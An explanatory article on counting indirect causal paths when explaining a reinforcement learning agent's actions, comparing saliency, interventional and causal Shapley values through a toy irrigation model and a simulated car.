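# Counting indirect causal paths when explaining an agent's action

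## How a state feature can reach an action by more than one route

An explanation of an agent's action often lists the inputs that mattered and how much each one mattered. Counting indirect causal paths means crediting an input for its influence on the action through other inputs, as well as for its direct influence. This problem is studied in explainable reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of systems that learned by trial and error. Most of the tools come from causal mediation analysis, a part of statistics that measures how much of an effect passes through intermediate variables.

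### An agent that waters a field

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step it receives a state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. It then receives a new state and a number called the reward. The agent tries to learn a policy, a rule that turns states into actions, that earns as much reward as possible over the long run. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) writes a state as a set of features, each with its own range of values. The policy is often a neural network, and people can't tell from its weights why it produced one action rather than another.

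Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that irrigates a crop to get a large yield at harvest. Each day, its policy chooses an amount of water based on the humidity, the crop's weight and the solar radiation. If the agent waters heavily one day, humidity is a plausible explanation, and it can affect the decision by two routes. Humidity is an input to the policy, so a different reading would have directly changed the amount of water. It also affects how well the crop grows, and therefore the crop's weight, which is another input to the policy.

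Some invented numbers make the two routes easy to follow. Let H be humidity, C crop weight and A the amount of water, and leave radiation out:

C = 3H

A = H + 2C

The first equation describes the field and the second is the policy. The plus signs keep the arithmetic easy, but a sensible policy would water less on a humid day, as the one in Wang and colleagues' simulation does.

### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

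A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever changing the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. The graph for the toy field has three arrows: from humidity to water, from humidity to crop weight, and from crop weight to water. Crop weight is a mediator because it lies between humidity and water. The arrow from humidity to crop weight is called a same-step edge because it joins two features of the same state at the same time step. Without this edge, humidity would have only the direct route to water.

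A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything that affects the variable but is missing from the graph. For crop weight, the noise might include the temperature or the carbon dioxide in the air, so a more complete version of the first equation is C = 3H + U. If humidity is 2 one day and the crop weighs 7, then U must be 1, and the policy gives 2 + 14 = 16 units of water. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) show in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the standard settings of reinforcement learning all fit this form. In one of their examples, a shop manager decides each day whether to restock, and the manager's decision rule is one of the model's equations. A policy can therefore be part of the same model as the weather and the crop.

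An intervention, written do(H = 3) and read as "make humidity 3", sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. This differs from selecting the days when humidity happened to be 3, because those days may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more cloud and therefore less radiation. Bareinboim and colleagues give a clinic example in which the difference is large. Doctors give the better of two treatments only to the oldest patients, who in this model never recover whichever treatment they get. With one setting of the example's free parameter, the better treatment would cure 40 percent of patients if everybody got it, and the worse one 20 percent. The clinic's records show recovery rates of 0 percent for the better treatment and 25 percent for the worse one, so anyone relying on the records would choose the wrong treatment.

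A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case if one variable had been different and the noise terms had stayed the same. On the day in question, humidity was 2, crop weight was 7 and water was 16. Had humidity been 3, the noise term would still have been 1, so the crop would have weighed 9 + 1 = 10 and the policy would have given 3 + 20 = 23 units. Bareinboim and colleagues arrange questions on a ladder of seeing, doing and imagining, and they place explanation on the top rung, with counterfactuals. Explanation belongs there because an intervention alone gives an average over all the noise that might have occurred, whereas the farmer asked about one day.

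### Direct, indirect and total effect

In the counterfactual above, one extra unit of humidity raised the water from 16 to 23. That rise of 7 is the total effect, the change in the action when one feature changes and everything downstream is allowed to respond.

The direct effect is the change in the action when one feature changes and all the others stay fixed. If humidity rises to 3 while crop weight stays at 7, the policy gives 3 + 14 = 17, a rise of 1. This follows the usual definition, which Pearl gives in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001) as the sensitivity of the outcome to the cause while all other factors in the analysis are held fixed.

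The indirect effect is the change that reaches the action through other features. It was the hardest of the three effects to define. Holding the mediator, crop weight, fixed isolates the direct route, but no variable can be held fixed to block the direct route and leave the indirect one open. Holding humidity fixed blocks both. Pearl recounts that this difficulty had led people, himself included, to think the indirect effect had no operational meaning. He solved the problem by evaluating the outcome equation with a combination of values that would never occur in the field. Humidity stays at its old value of 2, while crop weight takes the value it would have had if humidity had been 3, which is 10. The policy then gives 2 + 20 = 22 units of water, so the indirect effect is 6.

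The two effects, 1 and 6, add up to the total effect of 7. Pearl proves that direct and indirect effects always add up to the total in linear models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, but they may not in other models. Wang and colleagues simulate an irrigation policy that multiplies a term containing humidity by a term containing crop weight, so a direct and an indirect effect measured from the same starting point can fail to add up to the total.

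Even in a linear model, the total effect can be smaller than either the direct or the indirect effect. Pearl repeats a well-known example from the philosophy of causation, in which a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The pill then raises the risk by one route and lowers it by the other. The same would happen in the field if the policy were A = −6H + 2C. An extra unit of humidity would take away 6 units of water directly and add 6 through the crop. The total effect would be zero even though both routes are active, and a farmer who saw only the total would conclude that humidity did not affect the watering.

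Real states have more than two features, and a chain may pass through several of them. A path-specific effect is the part of a total effect that a chosen path or set of paths carries. In the toy field, the only indirect path runs through crop weight, so its path-specific effect is the whole indirect effect of 6.

### What a saliency score measures

A saliency method scores each input by changing it alone and watching the output. In the form that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, with a small step δ, the score for humidity is

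saliency(H) = |A(H + δ, C) − A(H, C)| / δ

For the same day, with δ = 0.5, the policy gives 2.5 + 14 = 16.5 units of water with the altered humidity and 16 without it. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by δ gives a score of 1. Any other step gives the same score because the policy is linear. The score equals the size of the direct effect because C is the same in both terms of the formula. If crop weight had been allowed to respond to the humidity, it would have risen from 7 to 8.5 and the water to 19.5, and the score would have been (19.5 − 16) / 0.5 = 7.

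Scores like these are usually given as an importance vector, a list with one number per feature. For humidity and crop weight the saliency scores are (1, 2), since a unit of crop weight adds 2 units of water. If each feature gets its total effect instead, the vector is (7, 2). This reverses the order of the features, so the choice of measure determines which one the farmer hears about first. Most of humidity's 7 passes through crop weight, so 7 and 2 are not shares of a common total.

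If the policy instead ignores humidity, so that A = 2C, changing H with C held fixed does not change A, and the saliency score is 0. The total effect is still 6, because a more humid day would have meant a heavier crop, which gets more water. The same gap appears in a simulated car that Wang and colleagues study. The car's state includes the distance from the start and the distance to the end, but the policy uses only the distance to the end to choose the acceleration. Saliency gives the distance from the start a score of zero at every moment, even though it determines the distance to the end.

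| Policy | Saliency score for H | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = H + 2C | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| A = 2C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A = −6H + 2C | 6 | −6 | 6 | 0 |

Saliency methods for agents mostly deal with images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blur a small patch of the game screen, measure how much the policy's output changes, and repeat this across the screen to build a heat map. Their formula takes half the squared difference in the network's raw action scores and does not divide by δ, but they interpret the unsquared difference as an approximate gradient, which is the idea behind the formula above. The maps showed that one strong Pong agent, when lining up its shot, depended on little besides the position of its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. A direct effect is the right quantity for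 this finding because it concerns what the network uses.

The approach remains common. In a literature search that ends with 2024, Saulières lists 32 works that use saliency maps to explain single actions by the importance of features. Another 15 use SHAP and LIME, general-purpose methods that estimate each input's contribution by varying the inputs in many combinations.

### Where the proposal to count the rest came from

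Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, and Georgia Tech, developed the method that includes the missing 6 in an importance vector for a reinforcement learning agent. A journal version, *Causal explanation for reinforcement learning*, followed in *Applied Intelligence* in 2023. They mainly criticized methods they call associational, with the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues as the chief example. They objected that these methods capture only direct effects and look at a single time step, so yesterday's humidity cannot appear in the explanation of today's watering. The term "associational" is slightly unfair, because feeding a policy an altered input is itself an intervention, and the 1 it yields correctly answers a narrower question. The substantive objection is that these methods leave out the 6.

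Wang and colleagues also distinguish their work from two earlier causal approaches. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) attaches actions to the arrows of the graph. Its explanations run forward from the action, for example that the agent waters now to increase crop weight, which increases the yield. Wang and colleagues instead make the action a point in the graph, with arrows coming in from the features, which lets them quantify humidity's influence on the action. The other approach, published by Olson and colleagues in 2021, explains an action by generating an altered state in which the agent would have acted differently. Wang and colleagues fault it for ignoring the relations among the features of a state.

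About a year before Wang and colleagues, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) had already counted indirect effects for an agent of this kind. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, they explained a robot arm's policy with causal SHAP, a variant of SHAP in which changing one feature also shifts the features that depend on it. When the arm was pushing a lever, ordinary SHAP gave more weight to the distances between gripper and lever, while causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles, which determine where the gripper is. Wang and colleagues added a score from a counterfactual on one recorded action, and a way to extend it to earlier time steps.

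Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, still describe the use of causal inference to explain reinforcement learning as sparse. Outside reinforcement learning, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, found that a popular family of methods also misses indirect causal paths. These methods score inputs by following the model's gradient from a reference input to the actual one. When applied to models of gene activity, they rank a gene above the protein that regulates it, because the model responds most directly to the gene. The correction Michiels and colleagues propose, like that of Wang and colleagues, can give credit to a feature the model never uses, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether an explanation should include such dependencies.

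### The order of work

One has to address that disagreement before calculating anything. A farmer needs the direct effect, 1, to know what the network responds to, but may need the total effect, 7, to know how the weather shaped the watering. The next step is to draw the causal graph, since the indirect effect of 6 exists only if humidity affects crop weight. After estimating the graph's equations from data, one can compute the total effect for the action and separate the direct route from each indirect one. Dividing the credit is a separate step, because the 6 starts at humidity and passes through crop weight, so some of it could be credited to either feature. Chains that began on earlier days require copies of the graph joined end to end. The result then needs to be checked against the field, because a wrongly drawn arrow produces an indirect effect that looks as exact as a real one.

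## Deciding whether to explain the policy or the situation it acts in

In the irrigation example, an extra unit of humidity adds 1 unit of water if only the humidity value given to the policy changes, as when a faulty sensor reads too high. It adds 7 units if the day really is more humid, because the crop then grows heavier too.

Researchers disagree about which change an explanation should assume. Most of the argument has been about using Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, to explain predictions such as whether a borrower will default. The argument also applies to agents, but they differ from predictors in a way that makes some of the criticism less fair.

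### The case for explaining the policy alone

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true feature of an object from the number fed to the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but anyone with access to the algorithm can change the number without changing the object. They treat the algorithm as a small, separate causal system in which the inputs are the causes and the output is the effect, so explaining it doesn't require knowing how the true features influence one another in the world.

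If someone sets a group of inputs T to chosen values and leaves the remaining inputs R alone, the expected output is

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_R)]

where the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution. In the field, this means setting humidity to 3 while crop weight varies as it ordinarily does. The creators of SHAP had proposed something else in theory, which was to draw the remaining inputs from their distribution on occasions when the chosen inputs really have those values. Because that is hard to compute, their software used the ordinary distribution as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think that the approximation was the right quantity all along, and they wanted to stop other people from "improving" it.

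Their main example is a function that ignores one of its two inputs:

f(x1, x2) = x1

Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. Suppose both are 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to explain. Under the conditional approach, someone who learns only that x2 is 1 can infer that x1 is 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1, and learning x1 afterwards adds nothing. If they learn x1 first, x1 accounts for the whole rise and x2 adds nothing. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and gives each input 1/4, so x2 gets half of the credit even though the function never uses it.

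If one instead sets x2 to 1 and lets x1 vary as usual, the expected output stays at 1/2, so the unused input x2 gets 0 and x1 gets the full 1/2.

The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but the conditional Shapley values still gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to reveal when a model still relies, through correlated features, on a sensitive feature that a company has removed.

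The example is hard to dismiss for a developer debugging an agent, though, who wants to be told "no" when asking whether the network uses humidity if the network ignores it. Setting only the humidity input guarantees that answer. It also requires no causal graph of the field, so a mistake about how crops grow can't affect the result.

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests, which add less. For linear models, they multiplied each feature's coefficient by the distance of the feature's value from its mean, and found that unconditional Shapley values came closer to the result than conditional ones. But for a linear model that product is the unconditional Shapley value, so the test was almost bound to favor it. The test would also have counted a correct total effect as an error.

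### The case for including the situation

The example with two equal inputs is a strong argument against giving credit for correlation but a weaker one against total effects, because whether x2 has a total effect depends on why the inputs are always equal. If a third variable causes both, forcing x2 to change does not change x1, and the total effect of x2 is zero. If x2 causes x1, forcing x2 from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, even though the function never uses x2 directly.

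Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, base their proposal on this difference. They agree with Janzing and colleagues that one should intervene rather than observe, but they don't separate the features in the world from the model's inputs. An intervention therefore changes the feature itself and whatever depends on it. They compare four causal graphs that produce the same correlation between two features. In one, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone. In another, the season also affects the temperature, but the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season alone. The usual conditional Shapley values are the same for all four graphs. Causal Shapley values credit the season for bike rentals but don't credit the temperature for hotel occupancy, since a warm day doesn't change the season.

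Heskes and colleagues object that methods that set one input at a time give no credit to a root cause that acts only through other features, however strong its influence. A genetic marker might determine most of the measurements that a medical model uses and still score zero. They think people assign causes very differently, and appeal to norm theory, a psychological account in which people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal in the circumstances.

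Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Unconditional Shapley values attribute both predictions mostly to temperature, in nearly the same way. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, so causal Shapley values give the season a different share on each day. Someone who wants to understand the rental business would probably prefer the causal explanation, but someone checking the model could fairly reply that it received almost the same temperature on both days, so an explanation that gives temperature nearly the same role is correct. Heskes and colleagues did not test which explanation people find more useful, and they say that user studies should.

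The terminology makes this dispute needlessly hard to follow. In much of the literature, "interventional" Shapley values are the ones Janzing and colleagues defend, which come from intervening on the model's inputs. Values that come from intervening on the world are called "causal". In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) require a feature's score to come from changes in the model's output under "appropriate interventions". They conclude that interventional values fail this requirement because they miss indirect effects. But setting an input is also an intervention, so the conclusion follows only if one assumes that the appropriate interventions are those on the world.

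### States that cannot occur

Wang and colleagues also argue for letting the rest of the state respond because changing one feature while holding the others fixed may produce an invalid state, which they expect to make the importance scores inaccurate. In their car example, the distances from the start and to the end always add up to the length of the road, so changing only one of them produces an impossible state. The problem is milder in the toy field, where a humidity of 3 with a crop weight of 7 would require a noise term of −2, which might be rare but isn't impossible.

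This matters because training constrains a neural network's behaviour only near the states it was trained on. Elsewhere its output can be almost anything, and a score that depends on that output may have little to do with how the agent normally behaves. Two of the three researchers who argued for explaining the algorithm alone have since accepted that this is a problem. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) note that such scores are sensitive to a model's behaviour outside the data distribution, which may be irrelevant in practice. They restrict the evaluations to realistic inputs, but still consider the conditional approach misleading because it depends too heavily on how the inputs are distributed.

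Sometimes one needs to examine impossible states. A broken humidity sensor can produce combinations of readings that would never occur in a real field, and a farmer would want to know beforehand how the policy will respond. So the objection is strongest when the question is about ordinary operation.

The total effect compares the real state (2, 7) with (3, 10), which satisfies the field's equation with the same noise. Splitting the total into direct and indirect effects requires stranger states, (3, 7) for the direct effect and (2, 10) for the indirect one. Someone who adopts total effects to avoid strange states therefore still has to evaluate the policy at them to find how much of the influence was indirect.

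### Whether saliency is "associational"

Wang and colleagues call saliency methods associational because replacing an intervention with conditioning in their own formula gives the saliency formula. Their method computes what the action would have been if someone had set humidity to 3, whereas saliency, in their account, computes what the action is given that the whole state is (3, 7).

For a policy that uses only the state, conditioning on the whole state and setting the whole state give the same answer. The policy gives 17 units when the state is (3, 7), whether that state occurred on its own or somebody typed it in. Conditioning misleads when something else affects both the condition and the outcome, as age did in the clinic example. Nothing does so here, because the policy has no other source of information. If a state never occurs, there are no days to condition on, but one can still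 feed the numbers to the network. A saliency method does this, so it is more accurately called an intervention on the input. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) likewise treats manipulating a model's inputs as an interventional question.

The label "association-based" fits predictors better than policies. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, also apply it to the effect of changing one input, and their example is a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the predicted number of drownings, but selling more ice cream wouldn't drown anybody. The test correctly identifies what causes the prediction, but it is wrong about what causes the drownings themselves. A policy outputs the action itself, not an estimate of something else, so the 17 units it outputs are the water that goes on the field.

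Cheng and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, changing an input has a non-zero average effect on the prediction exactly when that input is a direct cause of the real outcome. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, the data must reflect the causal graph faithfully and include every relevant variable, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. Even then, an input that acts only through other inputs has zero average effect, so a better model or more data would not make saliency detect indirect paths.

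"Associational" would be a fair description for an agent only when the explainer fits a substitute for the policy to recorded states and actions instead of querying the policy itself. If two inputs always move together in the records, the fit can't show which of them the policy uses, and the resulting score may reflect only their correlation. Wang and colleagues' own method can have this problem, because it learns an equation for the action from recorded trajectories.

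They also say that the two methods agree when the feature affects no other feature, the policy is deterministic and there are no noise terms. In the toy field, removing the arrow from humidity to crop weight is enough to make both scores 1. The main disagreement is over whether the explanation should include that arrow.

### What the loan experiment tested

Chen and colleagues tried to settle part of the dispute by experiment. They argued that neither kind of Shapley value is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether one wants to be true to the model or true to the data. Their example of being true to the model was a bank whose rejected applicants want to know what they would have to change to get a loan.

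In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional Shapley value and again by observational (also called conditional) Shapley value. They then went down each ranking, setting up to ten features to their average values one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking. The observational ranking had given credit to features with little or no effect on the model's prediction, so changing them hardly lowered the log odds.

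The result is correct but almost guaranteed. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, and a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the weight is 0.5 and the applicant is 4 above the average, the Shapley value is 2, and setting the feature to the average lowers the log odds by exactly 2. The interventional ranking therefore puts the most effective changes first by construction, as Chen and colleagues more or less point out.

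The experiment also didn't measure causal total effects. Neither ranking used a causal graph, and the experimenters changed one number while holding the others fixed. A real applicant can't do that. An applicant who takes a second job to raise her income may also pay off a debt, and the bank's model may use both figures. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) makes this point about advice to people a model has rejected. Their actions are interventions in the world with downstream effects, so advice based only on changing inputs may be inefficient or impossible to follow. The applicants asked what they would have to change, and answering them requires knowing how their circumstances affect one another as well as how the bank's model works.

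To illustrate being true to the data, Chen and colleagues used gene activity in leukemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise, and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than interventional ones did. The sparse model tended to put weight on one gene from each correlated group, and the observational values spread that gene's credit to the others. Interventional values also improved when the researchers switched to a type of regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

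This experiment doesn't test indirect effects either, because all 40 genes were direct causes of the response by design. A gene that influenced the response only by regulating one of them would have counted as a mistake.

### Where the explained system ends

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) helps explain why both sides can be right. It starts with a causal graph that includes the features and the model's output, then divides the graph in two with a cut called an explanation boundary. Variables without causes go on one side and the output goes on the other, but the cut can run anywhere in between. Everything on the output's side counts as the "model" being explained, which can include parts of the world such as a lawn or a crop.

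Their example is a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, which affect whether the pavement is wet. The model takes all four as inputs but uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. If the boundary lies right next to the model, the season and the rain get no credit. If it lies just after the season, the system to explain contains the rain, the sprinkler, the pavement and the model. The season is then the only input, so it gets all the credit.

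The toy field works the same way. With the boundary around the policy, the system is

A = H + 2C

and humidity has a coefficient of 1. To move the boundary outwards so that the crop is inside, one substitutes the crop's equation, C = 3H + U, for C:

A = H + 2(3H + U) = 7H + 2U

Humidity now has a coefficient of 7. Both numbers are direct effects, but in different systems. The total effect of humidity on the policy's action is its direct effect when the policy and crop are treated as one system.

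This removes the apparent contradiction, but somebody still has to choose a boundary. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg avoid the choice by giving credit to the graph's arrows rather than to the features, so one set of scores fits every boundary. That gives the user more information, but a farmer who wants a single number for humidity still has to choose a boundary.

A sensible rule is to limit the explanation to whatever the person asking might blame or change. A developer who suspects a fault in the network should explain only the policy, because if the explanation also covers the crop, an odd score could come from either one. A farmer planning for wetter summers should include the crop, since it will respond to the weather too.

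### Matching the quantity to the question

Several papers from 2026 reach a similar position. Karimi sorts the questions people ask about AI systems by whether they concern the world, the model or a particular decision, and he holds that the amount of causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the user's goal. *CAS* (2026) treats the difference between a model's prediction and a reference prediction, and the effect of an intervention on the real outcome, as separate targets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks anyone who publishes Shapley values to name the kind they computed. It recommends the interventional kind for debugging and for causal reasoning, assuming the features can be changed independently. That assumption fails in the irrigated field, because nobody can make a day more humid without the crop responding.

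*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these papers, does not use the model at all. It estimates how much an outcome would change on average if each feature were set to a high rather than a low value. In one test case, a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature, much as humidity would if the policy ignored it. A standard SHAP analysis gives the upstream feature little importance, but their method detects its effect. They consider disagreements between the two kinds of score worth investigating, which seems right for agents too. If humidity has a direct effect of 0 and a total effect of 6, the farmer can conclude that it matters only because of what it does to the crop.

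The method works from a table of data without a causal graph. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects in simulated linear systems, but only 0.74 when there were hidden common causes. It reports averages, so it wouldn't explain a single day's watering.

The wording of most questions about an agent shows which quantity to compute. "Does the policy use humidity?" is about the network, so the direct effect answers it. One should check that effect in several states, because a policy that waters only above some threshold may not react to a small change on a particular day. The total effect answers questions about the world, such as "What would the agent have done on a more humid day?" Questions about variables the policy never receives, such as rainfall in the simulation by Wang and colleagues, also require the total effect, because there is no input to change.

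Path-specific effects are needed to tell whether humidity acted directly or through the crop. Sun and colleagues describe an operation that suits this question, which fixes the value that travels along a single arrow. Sending the extra unit of humidity only to the policy gives the direct effect of 1, and sending it only to the crop gives the indirect effect of 6.

Finally, an association is enough for someone who only wants to predict the watering from a humidity reading. In the toy field, the association equals the total effect as long as humidity is unrelated to the noise in crop weight. The two will differ if humid days also tend to be cool and temperature affects the crop.

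| Question | Quantity | What changes | Causal graph of the features needed? | Answer for one extra unit of humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy use this feature? | Direct effect | The input alone | No | 1 |
| What would the agent have done if the world had been different? | Total effect | The feature in the world, and everything it affects | Yes | 7 |
| Which route carried the influence? | Path-specific effects | The value sent along one arrow at a time | Yes | 1 directly, 6 through the crop |
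| What action should I expect, given this reading? | Association | Nothing; one compares days with different readings | No | 7 if humidity is unrelated to the noise |

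## Drawing the graph of which features influence which

In the toy field, the arrow from humidity to crop weight accounts for 6 of humidity's 7 units of total effect. Whoever draws the graph therefore determines most of that effect by including or omitting the arrow, before calculating anything. That arrow is also the hardest part of the graph to justify.

### Three kinds of arrow

Wang and colleagues use three kinds of arrow. Same-step arrows connect features within a step, such as humidity to crop weight. Policy arrows run from the features to the action, and transition arrows run from one step to the next. In their simulated field, humidity is 0.3 times the previous day's humidity plus 0.7 times the day's precipitation, so it has a transition arrow from the previous day's humidity and a same-step arrow from precipitation. The policy never receives precipitation, but precipitation belongs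 in the graph because it affects a feature the policy does receive.

Policy arrows are easy to draw. Wang and colleagues connect every feature to the action and rely on the fitted equation to give no weight to features the policy ignores. Transition arrows at least have a known direction, since today's weather can't affect yesterday's. For a same-step arrow, someone has to decide both whether two features are connected and which way the arrow points. Wang and colleagues assume someone has already made both decisions. They learn only the equations, fitting one variable at a time to recorded runs of the agent (1,000 runs for the field).

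### Whether features of the same state can affect one another

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. This seems to rule out edges between features in the same time step. Today's humidity and today's crop weight both come from yesterday's state and yesterday's watering, so neither should depend on the other. Wang and colleagues accept that the model implies this and defend their edges on other grounds.

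*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a robot whose state has six features, including its location and whether it has coffee. The features have 400 possible combinations, so one can also treat the state as a single variable with 400 values. A Markov decision process specifies how likely each of these values is to come next. It doesn't require the six features to be independent given the previous state and action.

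Suppose a state consists of two lamps, and at every step a coin toss turns both on or both off. Knowing the previous state doesn't help predict either lamp, but the two lamps always match. A graph whose arrows all come from the previous step can't represent this. *Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) uses same-step dependence to represent any Markov chain, a random process that moves from state to state without an agent. It numbers the states in binary and samples the first digit of the new state based on the previous state. Each later digit depends on the previous state and the new digits already sampled. *Identifiability and Transportability in Dynamic Causal Networks* (2016) also allows arrows within a step, provided they don't form a cycle.

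The mathematics therefore allows features to be statistically dependent within the same step even if neither influences the other. The lamps match because of the coin, so unscrewing one bulb wouldn't darken the other.

Wang and colleagues themselves defend the same-step edge with their practical point about impossible states, which is reasonable if the changed feature has time to affect the others. A crop doesn't get heavier the moment the air becomes humid, but it may by the end of the day. The same-step edge represents a process that finishes within one step. If the farmer took readings every hour, the same influence would need an arrow from one hour to a later one.

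The alternative is to unroll the graph in time, with a separate copy of each feature for each day and arrows that only run forward. Suppose humidity affects the crop's weight on the following day:

C(today) = 3H(yesterday) + U

A(today) = H(today) + 2C(today)

If humidity doesn't carry over from day to day, an extra unit of humidity today adds 1 unit of water today, and an extra unit yesterday adds 6. The effects still sum to 7, but they come from two separate humidity readings. A farmer who asks what the agent would have done had today been more humid gets 1 from this graph and 7 from the earlier one. Unrolling is the better choice whenever an influence takes at least one time step to act, because time fixes the arrow's direction. It doesn't help with features that are linked at every instant.

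### Mechanisms, definitions and common causes

Before drawing a same-step edge, one should ask why the two features vary together. Sometimes there is a real mechanism, as with humidity and growth. Wang and colleagues also tested their method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. The craft's position and angle affect whether its legs touch the ground, and leg contact is also an input to the policy. Their scores differed from saliency scores only for position and angle, the features that also influence the action through leg contact. The direction of these arrows is clear because raising the ground under the craft would change the leg contact without moving the craft.

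In other cases the features have a common cause. Clouds might bring rain, which raises the humidity, and also block the sun, which lowers the radiation. Humidity and radiation would then be correlated, but drying the air wouldn't raise the radiation. The graph needs a point for cloud cover with an arrow to each feature, and no arrow between the two. An agent's records always contain one common cause, the previous state. Two features that both depend on yesterday's state tend to be correlated today, so anyone estimating an arrow between features in the same time step should hold yesterday's values fixed.

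Some features are related by definition. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, discuss total cholesterol, which in their simplest example is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. An ordinary causal model lets you set each variable independently, so it would allow an LDL of 120, an HDL of 70 and a total of 180. Raising the total is also ambiguous, because LDL harms the arteries and HDL protects them. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) discusses the same example and suggests that perhaps no causal graph of total cholesterol and heart disease is adequate.

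Beckers and colleagues write the definition as a constraint instead of an arrow. In one of their examples, the temperature is 35 degrees Celsius, or 95 Fahrenheit, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40 Celsius. To find out what would happen at 104 Fahrenheit, one disconnects the Celsius variable from the equation that holds it at 35. The constraint then sets it to 40, and the patient gets heatstroke. Without the disconnection, the model has no solution, since the temperature can't be both 35 Celsius and 104 Fahrenheit.

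### A car with two measures of its position

The choice between an arrow and a constraint matters a great deal in Wang and colleagues' car experiment. The car starts at rest and has to stop at the end of a road of length X_goal in as little time as possible. Its state contains the velocity V, the distance travelled X and the distance left D. With A for the acceleration and Δt for the length of a step, the equations are

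V(t+1) = V(t) + A(t)Δt

X(t+1) = X(t) + V(t)Δt + ½A(t)Δt²

D(t+1) = X_goal − X(t+1)

The policy, which reads only D, accelerates as hard as it can while D is greater than v_max² / (2e_max), and after that it brakes as hard as it can. Here v_max is the top speed and e_max the greatest acceleration, so the threshold is the distance the car needs to stop from top speed. (The printed rule has its inequality reversed, which would make the car brake first and then accelerate towards the end, but the accompanying text gives the sensible order.)

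In an example with invented numbers, the road is 1,000 metres long, the top speed is 20 metres per second and the greatest acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The threshold is then 400 / 4 = 100 metres. The car has driven 895 metres, has 105 left and is accelerating. A saliency method with a step of 10 changes X to 905 and leaves D at 105. The policy still accelerates, so X scores 0.

With an arrow from X to D, setting X to 905 also changes D to 95, and the car brakes. The action changes from +2 to −2, and dividing that difference of 4 by 10 gives a score of 0.4. If X is set to 885 instead, the car keeps accelerating, so the score is 0. Wang and colleagues average the scores for an increase and a decrease, so X gets 0.2. D also gets 0.2, because lowering it to 95 makes the car brake and raising it to 115 doesn't change the action.

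In the actual simulation, the scores for X and D both peaked at 0.502, between steps 303 and 322, when the car switched from accelerating to braking. The score for the previous step's X had the same peak, offset by one step. The equal scores for X and D matter, but the value 0.502 means little on its own because it depends on the size of the change. The action can only jump by a fixed amount, so dividing by a larger change lowers the peak, although more steps then score above zero.

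Now reverse the arrow, so that D comes first and X follows from it:

D(t+1) = D(t) − V(t)Δt − ½A(t)Δt²

X(t+1) = X_goal − D(t+1)

Setting X to 905 no longer affects D. The car still has 105 metres left and keeps accelerating, so X scores 0 again, while D still scores 0.2. Both sets of equations fit every recorded state exactly, so no amount of data from this road could distinguish them. The causal score for X differs from its saliency score only because of an arrow that the researchers drew by hand.

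They justify the direction of the arrow from X to D physically, because the distance travelled causes the measurement of the distance left. But if D is a measurement, X presumably is too, and the car's actual position causes both. Changing the reading for X would then not change the reading for D, and X's influence on the action would be back at zero.

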